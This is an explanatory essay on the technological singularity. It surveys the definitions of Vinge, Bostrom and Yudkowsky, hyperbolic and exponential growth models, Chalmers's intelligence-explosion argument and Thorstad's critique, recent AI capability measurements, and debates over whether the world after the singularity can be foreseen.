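# The technological singularity and whether its questions can be anticipated

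## What does the singularity thesis claim?

The technological singularity is a supposed transition in which accelerating technology changes human affairs so much that they no longer follow the patterns known today. Most people who expect it think it will come through superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, economists and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and they have used the same name for several claims that can be true or false independently. A further argument is that people who live after the transition will have their own questions and worries, so it is a mistake to picture their world as the present one with its problems solved.

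### How the idea took shape

In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam's remark does not mention thinking machines.

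Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

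Both passages owe much of their fame to Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer who quoted them in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge took Ulam's word and Good's mechanism and defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the superhuman mind as the essence of the singularity. He described four ways such a mind might arise: a computer, a large network that "wakes up", an intimate link between person and machine, or a biological improvement of the human brain.

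Vinge also gave a date range. An acquaintance had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years, so he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He predicted that the human era would end shortly afterward. In *Technological Singularity*, an annotated reprint of the essay, Vinge (2013) kept a note from 2003 in which he called the range still reasonable. As of October 2026, about four years of it remain.

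The best-known date for the singularity is 2045. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by extrapolating the curves of technical progress, and he expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029. He repeated both dates in 2024. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI alignment to newcomers, the word "singularity" has gone out of fashion among researchers in that field, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Company executives have started using it again. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way and described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. His claim is about fast change and leaves open whether anyone can predict what comes after the singularity.

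### Three claims under one name

Arguments about the singularity tend to lose focus because people are often defending different ideas. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tried to narrow the debate by asking 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, found at least three distinct ideas in the word, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality means progress becomes so fast that its curve turns almost straight upwards. Superintelligence means minds far beyond the human level come into existence. Unpredictability means people cannot know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards.

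Bostrom stressed how strong the third idea is. Someone who accepts it believes that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not just scarce. This strong version is the unknowability claim. A weaker, related idea is the prediction horizon, the point in the future past which a given observer can no longer forecast usefully. Every forecaster has one, and it may be nearer for some subjects than for others.

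Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three claims together, but each can hold without the others. Von Neumann's version involves ever faster progress but no superhuman minds. Bostrom considered whether machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule could produce such a case. He expected them to bring very rapid progress by present standards, but doubted it would amount to a singularity because the design problems would be huge. Verticality without Superintelligence is therefore logically possible, even if it is unlikely in practice.

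Superintelligence could also arrive without acceleration. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) sketches a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant at X and machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, where a is the starting level, b the yearly gain and t the number of years. Machines overtake people when t reaches (X − a)/b, with no change in their rate of growth. People might still experience this as a sudden leap, because they notice differences in intelligence near their own level far better than differences well below it.

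Unpredictability neither requires the other two claims nor follows from them. No forecaster can say what the weather in Paris will be on a given afternoon next year, for reasons unrelated to runaway technology. Bostrom thought that the other two claims might both come true while people could still predict some things about the aftermath with reasonable confidence, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

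If it turned out that way, would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one, with Vinge mistaken about its nature? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but a useful one to settle so that people don't talk past each other. Vinge partly settled it in his reply to critics, where he reduced his view to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and it would bring advances "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This is a good deal weaker than the "opaque wall across the future" he had described in 1993, and much easier to defend.

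Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, drew a similar map in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had founded. He named three schools, Accelerating Change, Intelligence Explosion and Event Horizon, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support one another. The strong ones collide. Consider someone who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the machines of 2099. That forecaster has to deny that smarter minds would make the future unpredictable, and also that they would push progress off the old curve. Yudkowsky's middle school does not quite match Bostrom's middle idea. Bostrom's Superintelligence is an outcome, while an intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design better machines at a growing pace, and the outcome could come about without the process. (Yudkowsky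 also credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", which Ulam had put into print decades before.)

Sandberg counted nine meanings in the literature and observed that Vinge's essay alone uses several of them. He thought they fell mainly into the familiar groups of accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. In the 1990s he had worked with a different set, which the writer Damien Broderick passed on in Hanson's exchange: a "transcension" into something completely unlike us, a wall past which events become too strange to predict, and an inflexion point, when progress is fastest and starts to slow. The inflexion point has no counterpart in Bostrom's list or Yudkowsky's. Someone who uses the word in this sense can believe in a singularity and also believe that technology will one day level off.

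### What the word means in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function has no proper value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. An exponential curve has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on every date. To become infinite on a date T, it would have to grow differently, for example like 1/(T − t), where t is the current date. Few people, if any, expect technology to do that. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has nonetheless led critics to suppose that the thesis requires this, and to dismiss it as unphysical.

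Physicists treat a singularity in their equations as a warning about the equations. When a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities are sure to set in, according to an essayist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but we can infer nothing more from the singularity. On this reading, a growth curve that reaches infinity in some future year is evidence that the curve will stop applying before then. Either a superintelligence or a shortage of electricity could follow.

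The comparison with black holes has caused more trouble, because a black hole's horizon and its singularity are in different places. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, explain Vinge's idea by likening the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which hides whatever lies behind it. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the horizon, the region where light and everything else disappears from view, from the singularity, the anomaly at the centre. Stephen Hawking wrote that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

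In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the known laws still work at the horizon, though people often mistakenly place that breakdown there. A traveller who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. No signal from inside could reach a physicist who stayed outside, so she could not observe what happened to the traveller next, but she could still calculate much of it.

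The two halves of the metaphor therefore support different claims. If the future transition resembles a horizon, people today lack observations from the far side, as they do from any future, but they may still reason about it from laws that hold on both sides. Only if it resembles the singularity at the centre, where such reasoning fails too, does the metaphor support the unknowability claim. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's exchange, wanted to replace "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", since a horizon implies an observer and never stays in place. He was thinking of the horizon sailors see, which, unlike a black hole's, moves back as they approach.

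### From the future to its questions

So far the dispute has been about what will happen. The further argument, about what people will want to know, runs as follows.

1. Technology is accelerating towards a transition.
2. Foresight fails beyond that transition.
3. Great changes in the past replaced the questions that people asked, and did not only answer them.
4. Anyone who pictures the future as a finished utopia assumes that our questions stay the right ones.
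5. So nobody can now anticipate the questions of that future.

Parts of this idea appeared early. Vinge thought that even the kindest possible outcome would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected only by the limited channels of speech and writing. He expected minds that could merge, copy parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. In Hanson's exchange, Yudkowsky called it a common fault to ask how the singularity will alter our world, because people who ask this keep today's assumptions and imagine a single change to them. Vinge did not draw the full conclusion, however. He thought that some notions of ethics would still apply, and that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

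### Questions, presuppositions and concerns

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as a question. Many philosophers of language identify a question with the range of its possible answers. If a medieval merchant asks which road to Augsburg is free of robbers, the possible answers are the roads. His question also has a presupposition, something that must be true for it to have a correct answer, which is that at least one road is free of robbers. If robbers hold them all, the right response is to reject the question. A question is dissolved, rather than answered, when people drop it because they have rejected one of its presuppositions. Yudkowsky wanted to dissolve the question of what life would be like after the singularity. When asked it, he answered "Mu", a word from Zen Buddhism that people use to reject a question.

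A modern trader might ask whether a web page really belongs to her bank. The merchant could not have asked that, however clever he was, because he had no concept of a web page. A question is posable for people at a given time if they have its concepts and accept its presuppositions, so hers was not posable for him. But both want to protect their property from thieves. This is a concern, meaning something people care about, and the same concern can give rise to quite different questions in different centuries.

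Concerns can become obsolete too. Broderick wondered why anyone would steal goods that they could make themselves in a "matter-compiler", a machine that builds objects to order. In such a world the merchant's worry might disappear along with his question, or it might shift to whatever was still scarce, such as a famous original painting or a house with a view.

Failing to foresee an answer differs from failing to foresee a question. Good was wrong about when people would build an ultraintelligent machine, but he asked a question that people are still asking. Someone in his position can list the possible dates, assign them probabilities, say what evidence would count, and prepare for more than one. Someone who hasn't thought of the question can't do any of this, or even hold a mistaken view about the answer.

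This makes the step from premise 2 to the conclusion harder. Forecasters often fail to foresee answers rather than questions, and a person may be unable to predict how a war will end but still know what everyone will be asking about it. The conclusion therefore depends on premise 3, the historical evidence that great changes replace old questions. But anyone who holds the strong form of premise 2, that no regularity survives the singularity, cannot rely on that pattern continuing. The argument is easier to defend with Vinge's later and weaker wording, on which the future is harder to understand than past advances were but some patterns still carry over.

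Premise 4 contributes less than it seems to. It identifies an assumption behind pictures of a finished utopia but doesn't show that the assumption is false. Premise 1 mostly adds the claim that change will be fast. In the discussion that followed the 1998 comments, Hanson remarked that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard for us to envision, and that Vinge's radical step was to fit that change into a few years. New questions might well replace the ones people ask now even if change were slow, but if it were fast, people alive today would have to live with them.

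The conclusion has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one denies only that a person today can state the new questions themselves. She can still predict without contradiction that there will be some, and might even be able to say which concerns they will grow out of. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* similarly says that one can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions beyond present conception, without being able to say what they are.

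## Is technology accelerating towards such a point?

Technology can improve faster and faster without approaching a singularity at a particular date. Whether it is approaching one depends on how the speed of progress changes as technology improves.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

If the level of technology, x, starts at 1 and grows exponentially, it gains the same percentage every year. At 1 per cent a year (dx/dt = 0.01x), x takes about 70 years to double, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The yearly gains get bigger, but no date marks a change in the pattern of growth. The curve seems to bend where the steep part begins, but the position of the bend depends on the scale of the graph.

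Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with x. An example is dx/dt = 0.01x². At x = 1, growth is again 1 per cent a year, but at x = 2 it is 2 per cent, and at x = 4 it is 4 per cent. The solution is x = 100/(100 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, with the time halving at each step. The sum of these periods approaches 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into one century, and at t = 100 the formula divides by zero.

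| Year | x under exponential growth | x under hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.7 | no value |

The equation makes x infinite in year 100, which no real quantity can be. If x is the size of an economy, then four days before that point the economy is about 10,000 times its original size and will double again in less than two days. People would have to build a second copy of every factory and power station in that time. The equation leaves out physical limits such as the time concrete takes to set, so it stops describing a real economy before year 100.

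A well-known population forecast failed because it assumed that rapid growth would continue. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date is now five weeks away, and the world has a little over eight billion people. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the rapid growth of the twentieth century slowed, and that in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

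The AI researcher Walsh (2016) writes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many people who expect a singularity argue only for exponential growth. Exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion instead has hyperbolic growth, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, passing a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18.

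How fast intelligence appears to grow also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. This matters little for tonnes of steel, because everyone agrees what twice as much steel is, but there is no agreed meaning for "twice as intelligent".

### The record of economic growth

World output has a natural scale and a long history. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years for the first, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. Up to 1975, where that list ends, this looks much like the hyperbola above. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after it has taken longer.

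Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that world output has grown in a few exponential phases, each much faster than the last. He used 54 estimates of output going back two million years, the older ones worked out from population figures. The exponential phases fitted these estimates with an error of less than 2 per cent, compared with an average error of 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. In the version Hanson preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. Industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy approaches only gradually. On this view, history has had long periods of steady growth and a few jumps, each of which multiplied the growth rate by more than a hundred, rather than a smooth acceleration towards a point.

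Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every week or two. In Hanson's simulation of such a transition, output grows by a larger factor in the six years after the first noticeable change than in the previous two million years. He expected many readers to dismiss this as too fantastic, but answered that a similar forecast made before farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such a phase within a century.

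The forecast is only weakly supported, because it extrapolates from two or three jumps and depends heavily on the choice of model. A version with four exponential phases fits almost as well, but allows the next doubling time to be anything from 18 days to four years. The preferred model also implies that the actual doubling time, which Hanson put at roughly 15 years, should have been falling towards 6.3 years, but it has risen.

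The slowdown may be partly due to people having fewer children as they get richer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that population growth falls at very high levels of development, and that the population could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years unless fertility changed radically. Machines that could replace human workers might remove this limit, since factories can make them faster than people can raise children. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. The historical data are also very poor. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built an elaborate statistical model, doubted whether the mathematics gave more insight than an informal verbal debate.

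The economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked instead for early signs in modern statistics. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012, but productivity in the wider economy did not rise at anything like that rate. Nordhaus's explanation is that people also need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. Whether cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. If it is above 1, information takes a growing share of spending as its price falls, and overall growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the share shrinks. Even if computing then became almost free, people would spend nearly all their money on things like haircuts,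 and the economy could grow only as fast as productivity in those services.

According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, one of Nordhaus's simulations sets the elasticity at 1.25, keeps labour constant and makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth then accelerates although the pace of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six predictions of what should happen as a singularity approaches, and the data trended in the opposite direction on four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been rising, but it was slowing. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on a discussion forum, interprets this as not before 2100.

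These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way when Nordhaus made them. They are weaker evidence about later decades because the elasticity can change, as it would if a machine could cut hair. Nordhaus wanted a scoreboard that people would keep up to date.

### When improvement can sustain itself

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, unlike Nordhaus's simulation, requires machines that improve machines. Whether it happens depends on two opposing effects. A better AI system speeds up research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next improvement takes more work. The process keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research more than enough to offset the extra work the next one takes.

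Suppose a laboratory spends a year making its AI system 10 per cent better, and research then runs 10 per cent faster. If the next 10 per cent gain needs 5 per cent more work, it will take about eleven and a half months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many steps will, on paper, fit into 22 years. But if each gain needs 20 per cent more work than the one before, the second will take 13 months and the third longer still, so progress will slow down even though each gain speeds up research.

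More generally, let research speed grow as xᵃ, and let the work needed for a further 1 per cent gain in x grow as xᵇ. Then dx/dt = c·x^(1+a−b), where c is a constant. When a equals b, growth is exponential. When a is larger, x reaches infinity at a finite date, and a difference of exactly 1 gives the x² law from the start of this section. When b is larger, the growth rate keeps falling. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is largely about whether a is larger than b, and for how long.

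Bostrom writes the same relation as a fraction, with the design effort applied to a system on top and its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement, below. He gets hyperbolic growth by letting effort rise in step with intelligence while recalcitrance falls. His evidence for falling recalcitrance is Moore's law, and he assumes that roughly constant effort doubled the capability of computers every 18 months. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research. Other fields show a similar pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

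So b is above zero, and the chip figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Moore's law gives about 21 doublings over that period, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. That increase is a serious burden for an industry that depends on human engineers, but it might not be for AI researchers that run on chips, because a chip twice as good could run twice as many of them. The condition would hold if doubling the number of researchers produced even 20 per cent more useful work.

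The calculation assumes, however, that all parts of the work can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Mining, building chip plants and generating electricity could plausibly be the slow tenth.

### Chalmers's argument

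The most careful case for an intelligence explosion comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, and Chalmers also calls it superintelligence. The argument runs:

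1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

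Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. A critic could reject the first by holding, for example, that a non-physical mind steers the brain, and the second by holding that evolution was enormously lucky. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over a half, and in 2010 said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

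Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more accurate simulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Walsh objects that a program that gets better at recognising speech does not thereby get better at improving learning algorithms, and that in 2016 people were still making those improvements.

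Premise 3 repeats Good's reasoning in stricter form. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can design a system that exceeds it by at least δ, and each later system can do the same, the series eventually reaches AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that it could fail. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above where it began.

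The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, though. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence on some reasonable scale, 49 steps of 10 per cent are enough. The argument also requires only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of it, such as skill at programming, rather than a single thing called intelligence, provided that ability is linked to others that people care about. Chalmers found such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

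*The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries, includes a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in Berkeley. A superteacher could teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, and nobody expects a teaching explosion, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis fails for teachers, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains can absorb only so much. Software differs in a relevant way because it has no fixed brain size, but somebody still has to show that the thesis holds for it.

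### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the claim that intelligence would keep growing explosively. He argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence and that Chalmers offers very little. Chalmers's main passage supporting the proportionality thesis compares Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

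Thorstad finds two faults with this argument. It considers only one moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it isn't evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. It also treats intelligence as if it were skill at design, though some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers. Both criticisms are correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis with hardly any direct support. Chalmers himself called the thesis the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentators concentrated on it.

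Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A study by Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

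The best reply is that although ideas get harder to find, and each advance therefore needs more effort, the amount of effort available could also grow. Thorstad accepts in a footnote that his point about falling research productivity is not about the supply of researchers. Training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, while copying a program takes minutes. Some growth models therefore allow an explosion even when they include falling research productivity. Chalmers similarly argues that speed would matter even if designs soon stopped getting cleverer, since a being that did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us.

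Physical limits are harder to assess. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Nobody in this debate thinks that growth can go on for ever, and Chalmers explicitly denies it. He thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near what physics allows, because evolution would have had to stop by chance just short of the limit. If he is right, physical limits rule out infinite growth but leave room for AI++. They could still make progress towards it slow, which would be enough for Thorstad's argument, since the hypothesis he rejects is one of rapid growth.

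Thorstad shows that confidence in an intelligence explosion isn't justified, but not that an explosion is unlikely enough to ignore. The further argument, about the questions people will ask after the transition, may not depend on an explosion. Machines moderately more capable than people could lead to new questions even if the gap were much smaller than the one between people and mice.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

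Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of machine performance that consistently grows exponentially. One candidate now is the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates for each model. It is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

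METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months counting from 2019, but every 89 days counting from 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the recent values by up to 20 per cent, and other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months. Progress on this measure has clearly sped up, but it is much less clear whether the doubling time keeps getting shorter, as in hyperbolic growth, or fell once and then stayed constant, as in Hanson's jumps. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and that is the range where the shape of the curve would be most interesting.

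The horizon also can't show why models improve. Companies have been spending far more on chips and researchers, which could explain the improvement. An 18-fold increase in effort kept Moore's law going without any intelligence explosion. Finding out whether AI is now speeding up its own development requires looking inside the laboratories, which supply most of the figures themselves.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the 26 per cent figure was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That month OpenAI announced, based on its own measurements, that it had built an "automated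 research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on.

These reports undercut Walsh's remark that only human intelligence improves learning algorithms, but they give shares of work rather than speed-ups. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would run about 35 per cent faster. At 80 per cent it would run five times as fast, but writing code is only one part of research. The reports also don't measure how much harder the next improvement has become. Without knowing both the speed-up and the increase in difficulty, nobody can tell whether a exceeds b.

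### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some people think the singularity has already begun. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, Sam Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the take-off had started. According to an opinion article in Fair Observer, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity and that 2026 was the year of the singularity.

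Altman later describes the singularity as a single exponential curve, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that we are past the horizon, because an exponential curve has no horizon. If he means only that technology is changing quickly, he is right, but people could have said the same in 1900, when world output had just doubled in 40 years and the previous doubling had taken a century.

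The claim that technology is accelerating towards a singularity can be tested if it means that an intelligence explosion in Good's sense is under way. Equal gains in capability should then take less and less time, even when a laboratory's budget, chips and human staff stay the same. A company could check this by giving similar research problems to two teams, one with its newest model and one without, and repeating the comparison with each new model. For an explosion to be under way, the assisted team's advantage would have to grow faster than the effort that each further gain requires. Outsiders would need to choose the problems and time the teams, because the companies have an interest in the result.

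Economic growth offers a slower test that anyone can run. World output grows at about 3 per cent a year, doubling in about 23 years. In the first noticeable year of Hanson's simulated transition, the growth rate rises by about a twentieth, which would take it from 3 per cent to less than 3.2. Statisticians could not distinguish that from an ordinary good year, so a singularity that began in 2026 might not show up in the figures yet. By 2032, however, the change would be obvious, because on Hanson's timetable the economy would have grown more than in all previous history.

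## Would human foresight fail beyond it?

The second premise of the argument about future questions is that foresight fails beyond the transition. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 Wired interview, Vernor Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". One argument for this claim is that superhuman minds would be too far above ours for us to understand or predict them. The other is that change would become too fast for anyone to see far ahead.

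### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, quotes a 1997 interview in which Vinge gave his favourite analogy. If someone with a time machine brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, they could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Vinge thought he would love it. A goldfish that received the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Ordinary progress leaves people in Twain's position, but superhuman minds would leave them in the goldfish's. As an argument, it runs:

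1. Superhuman minds would be as far above people as people are above goldfish.
2. A goldfish can't understand human affairs, however patiently someone explains them.
3. So people couldn't understand the affairs of superhuman minds.

Robin Hanson, in his comment for the 1998 exchange, disputed the idea that minds form a single scale on which each can understand only those slightly above it. A goldfish doesn't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems, which handle a few kinds of task, and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Hanson accepted that understanding the new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. People had already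 learned a lot about quantum computers, for example, after only a few years of serious thought.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, compared a computer with four kilobytes of memory to one with sixteen megabytes. The second is far more powerful, but both are computers, unlike a wristwatch. He thought it was a matter of faith to believe in a second gap, above people, like the one between a wristwatch and a computer.

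Being able to understand something in principle may not be much use, though. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), a message to an online mailing list, Hanson described people as slow, with limited and unreliable memory, but thought that enough of them with enough time could understand just about anything important. But they might not have enough time. A schoolchild could check any line of a billion-line calculation, but at ten seconds a line she would need more than 300 years to check them all.

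The analogy also blurs the difference between understanding something and foreseeing it. Twain could have understood 1997 within two days of arriving, but he couldn't have described it in 1897. If superhuman minds one day explained their concerns to us, we might understand them all without having been able to guess any of them beforehand. So even if Hanson is right that people could understand such minds, they may not be able to foresee what those minds will do.

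It is also possible to predict something without understanding it. A dog can know that its owner comes home at six without knowing what an office is. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion of Vinge's idea, made a similar point about insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, which helps them escape the people who try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well by living close to people. None of these insects understands human life, but their behaviour fits the small part of it that matters to them. Finney concluded that people might also be able to predict some simple things about superhuman minds.

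The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because natural selection shaped insects' habits over countless encounters with large animals, whereas people would have had no encounters with superhuman minds before the transition. A butterfly's wariness also doesn't help when a farmer ploughs up the meadow where it lays its eggs.

### A wall or a fog

Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can know whether a decision made today would make that world better or worse, and there is no reason to prefer one way of getting there over another. This doesn't show that the unknowability claim is false, but it is a problem for anyone who accepts the claim and also gives advice. Vinge, for example, hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer, but he couldn't have known that if the world after the singularity were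 completely unknowable.

Bostrom also distinguished predicting a world from knowing what it would be like to live in it. Suppose someone correctly predicts that superhuman minds will fill space with as much pleasure as possible. She may have no idea what those pleasures feel like, or what arrangement of matter would produce them. In that sense the minds could be as incomprehensible to her as people are to goldfish, but she would still have predicted something very important about them.

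The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also commented, thought an event could be predictable without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could reasonably give it a very high probability. A future is completely unpredictable only if there is no reason to think any possibility likelier than any other. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say this about a world with superhuman machines, even though predictions about it might be much less reliable than predictions are now.

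Hanson likewise saw no sharp horizon. He thought our view of the future fades into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has. On this view, foresight fails first for details and distant events, and better methods could extend it. Hanson added that Vinge had used present-day concepts of mind to work out how strange future minds might be. If those concepts were useless beyond the transition, they couldn't support the prediction of strangeness either.

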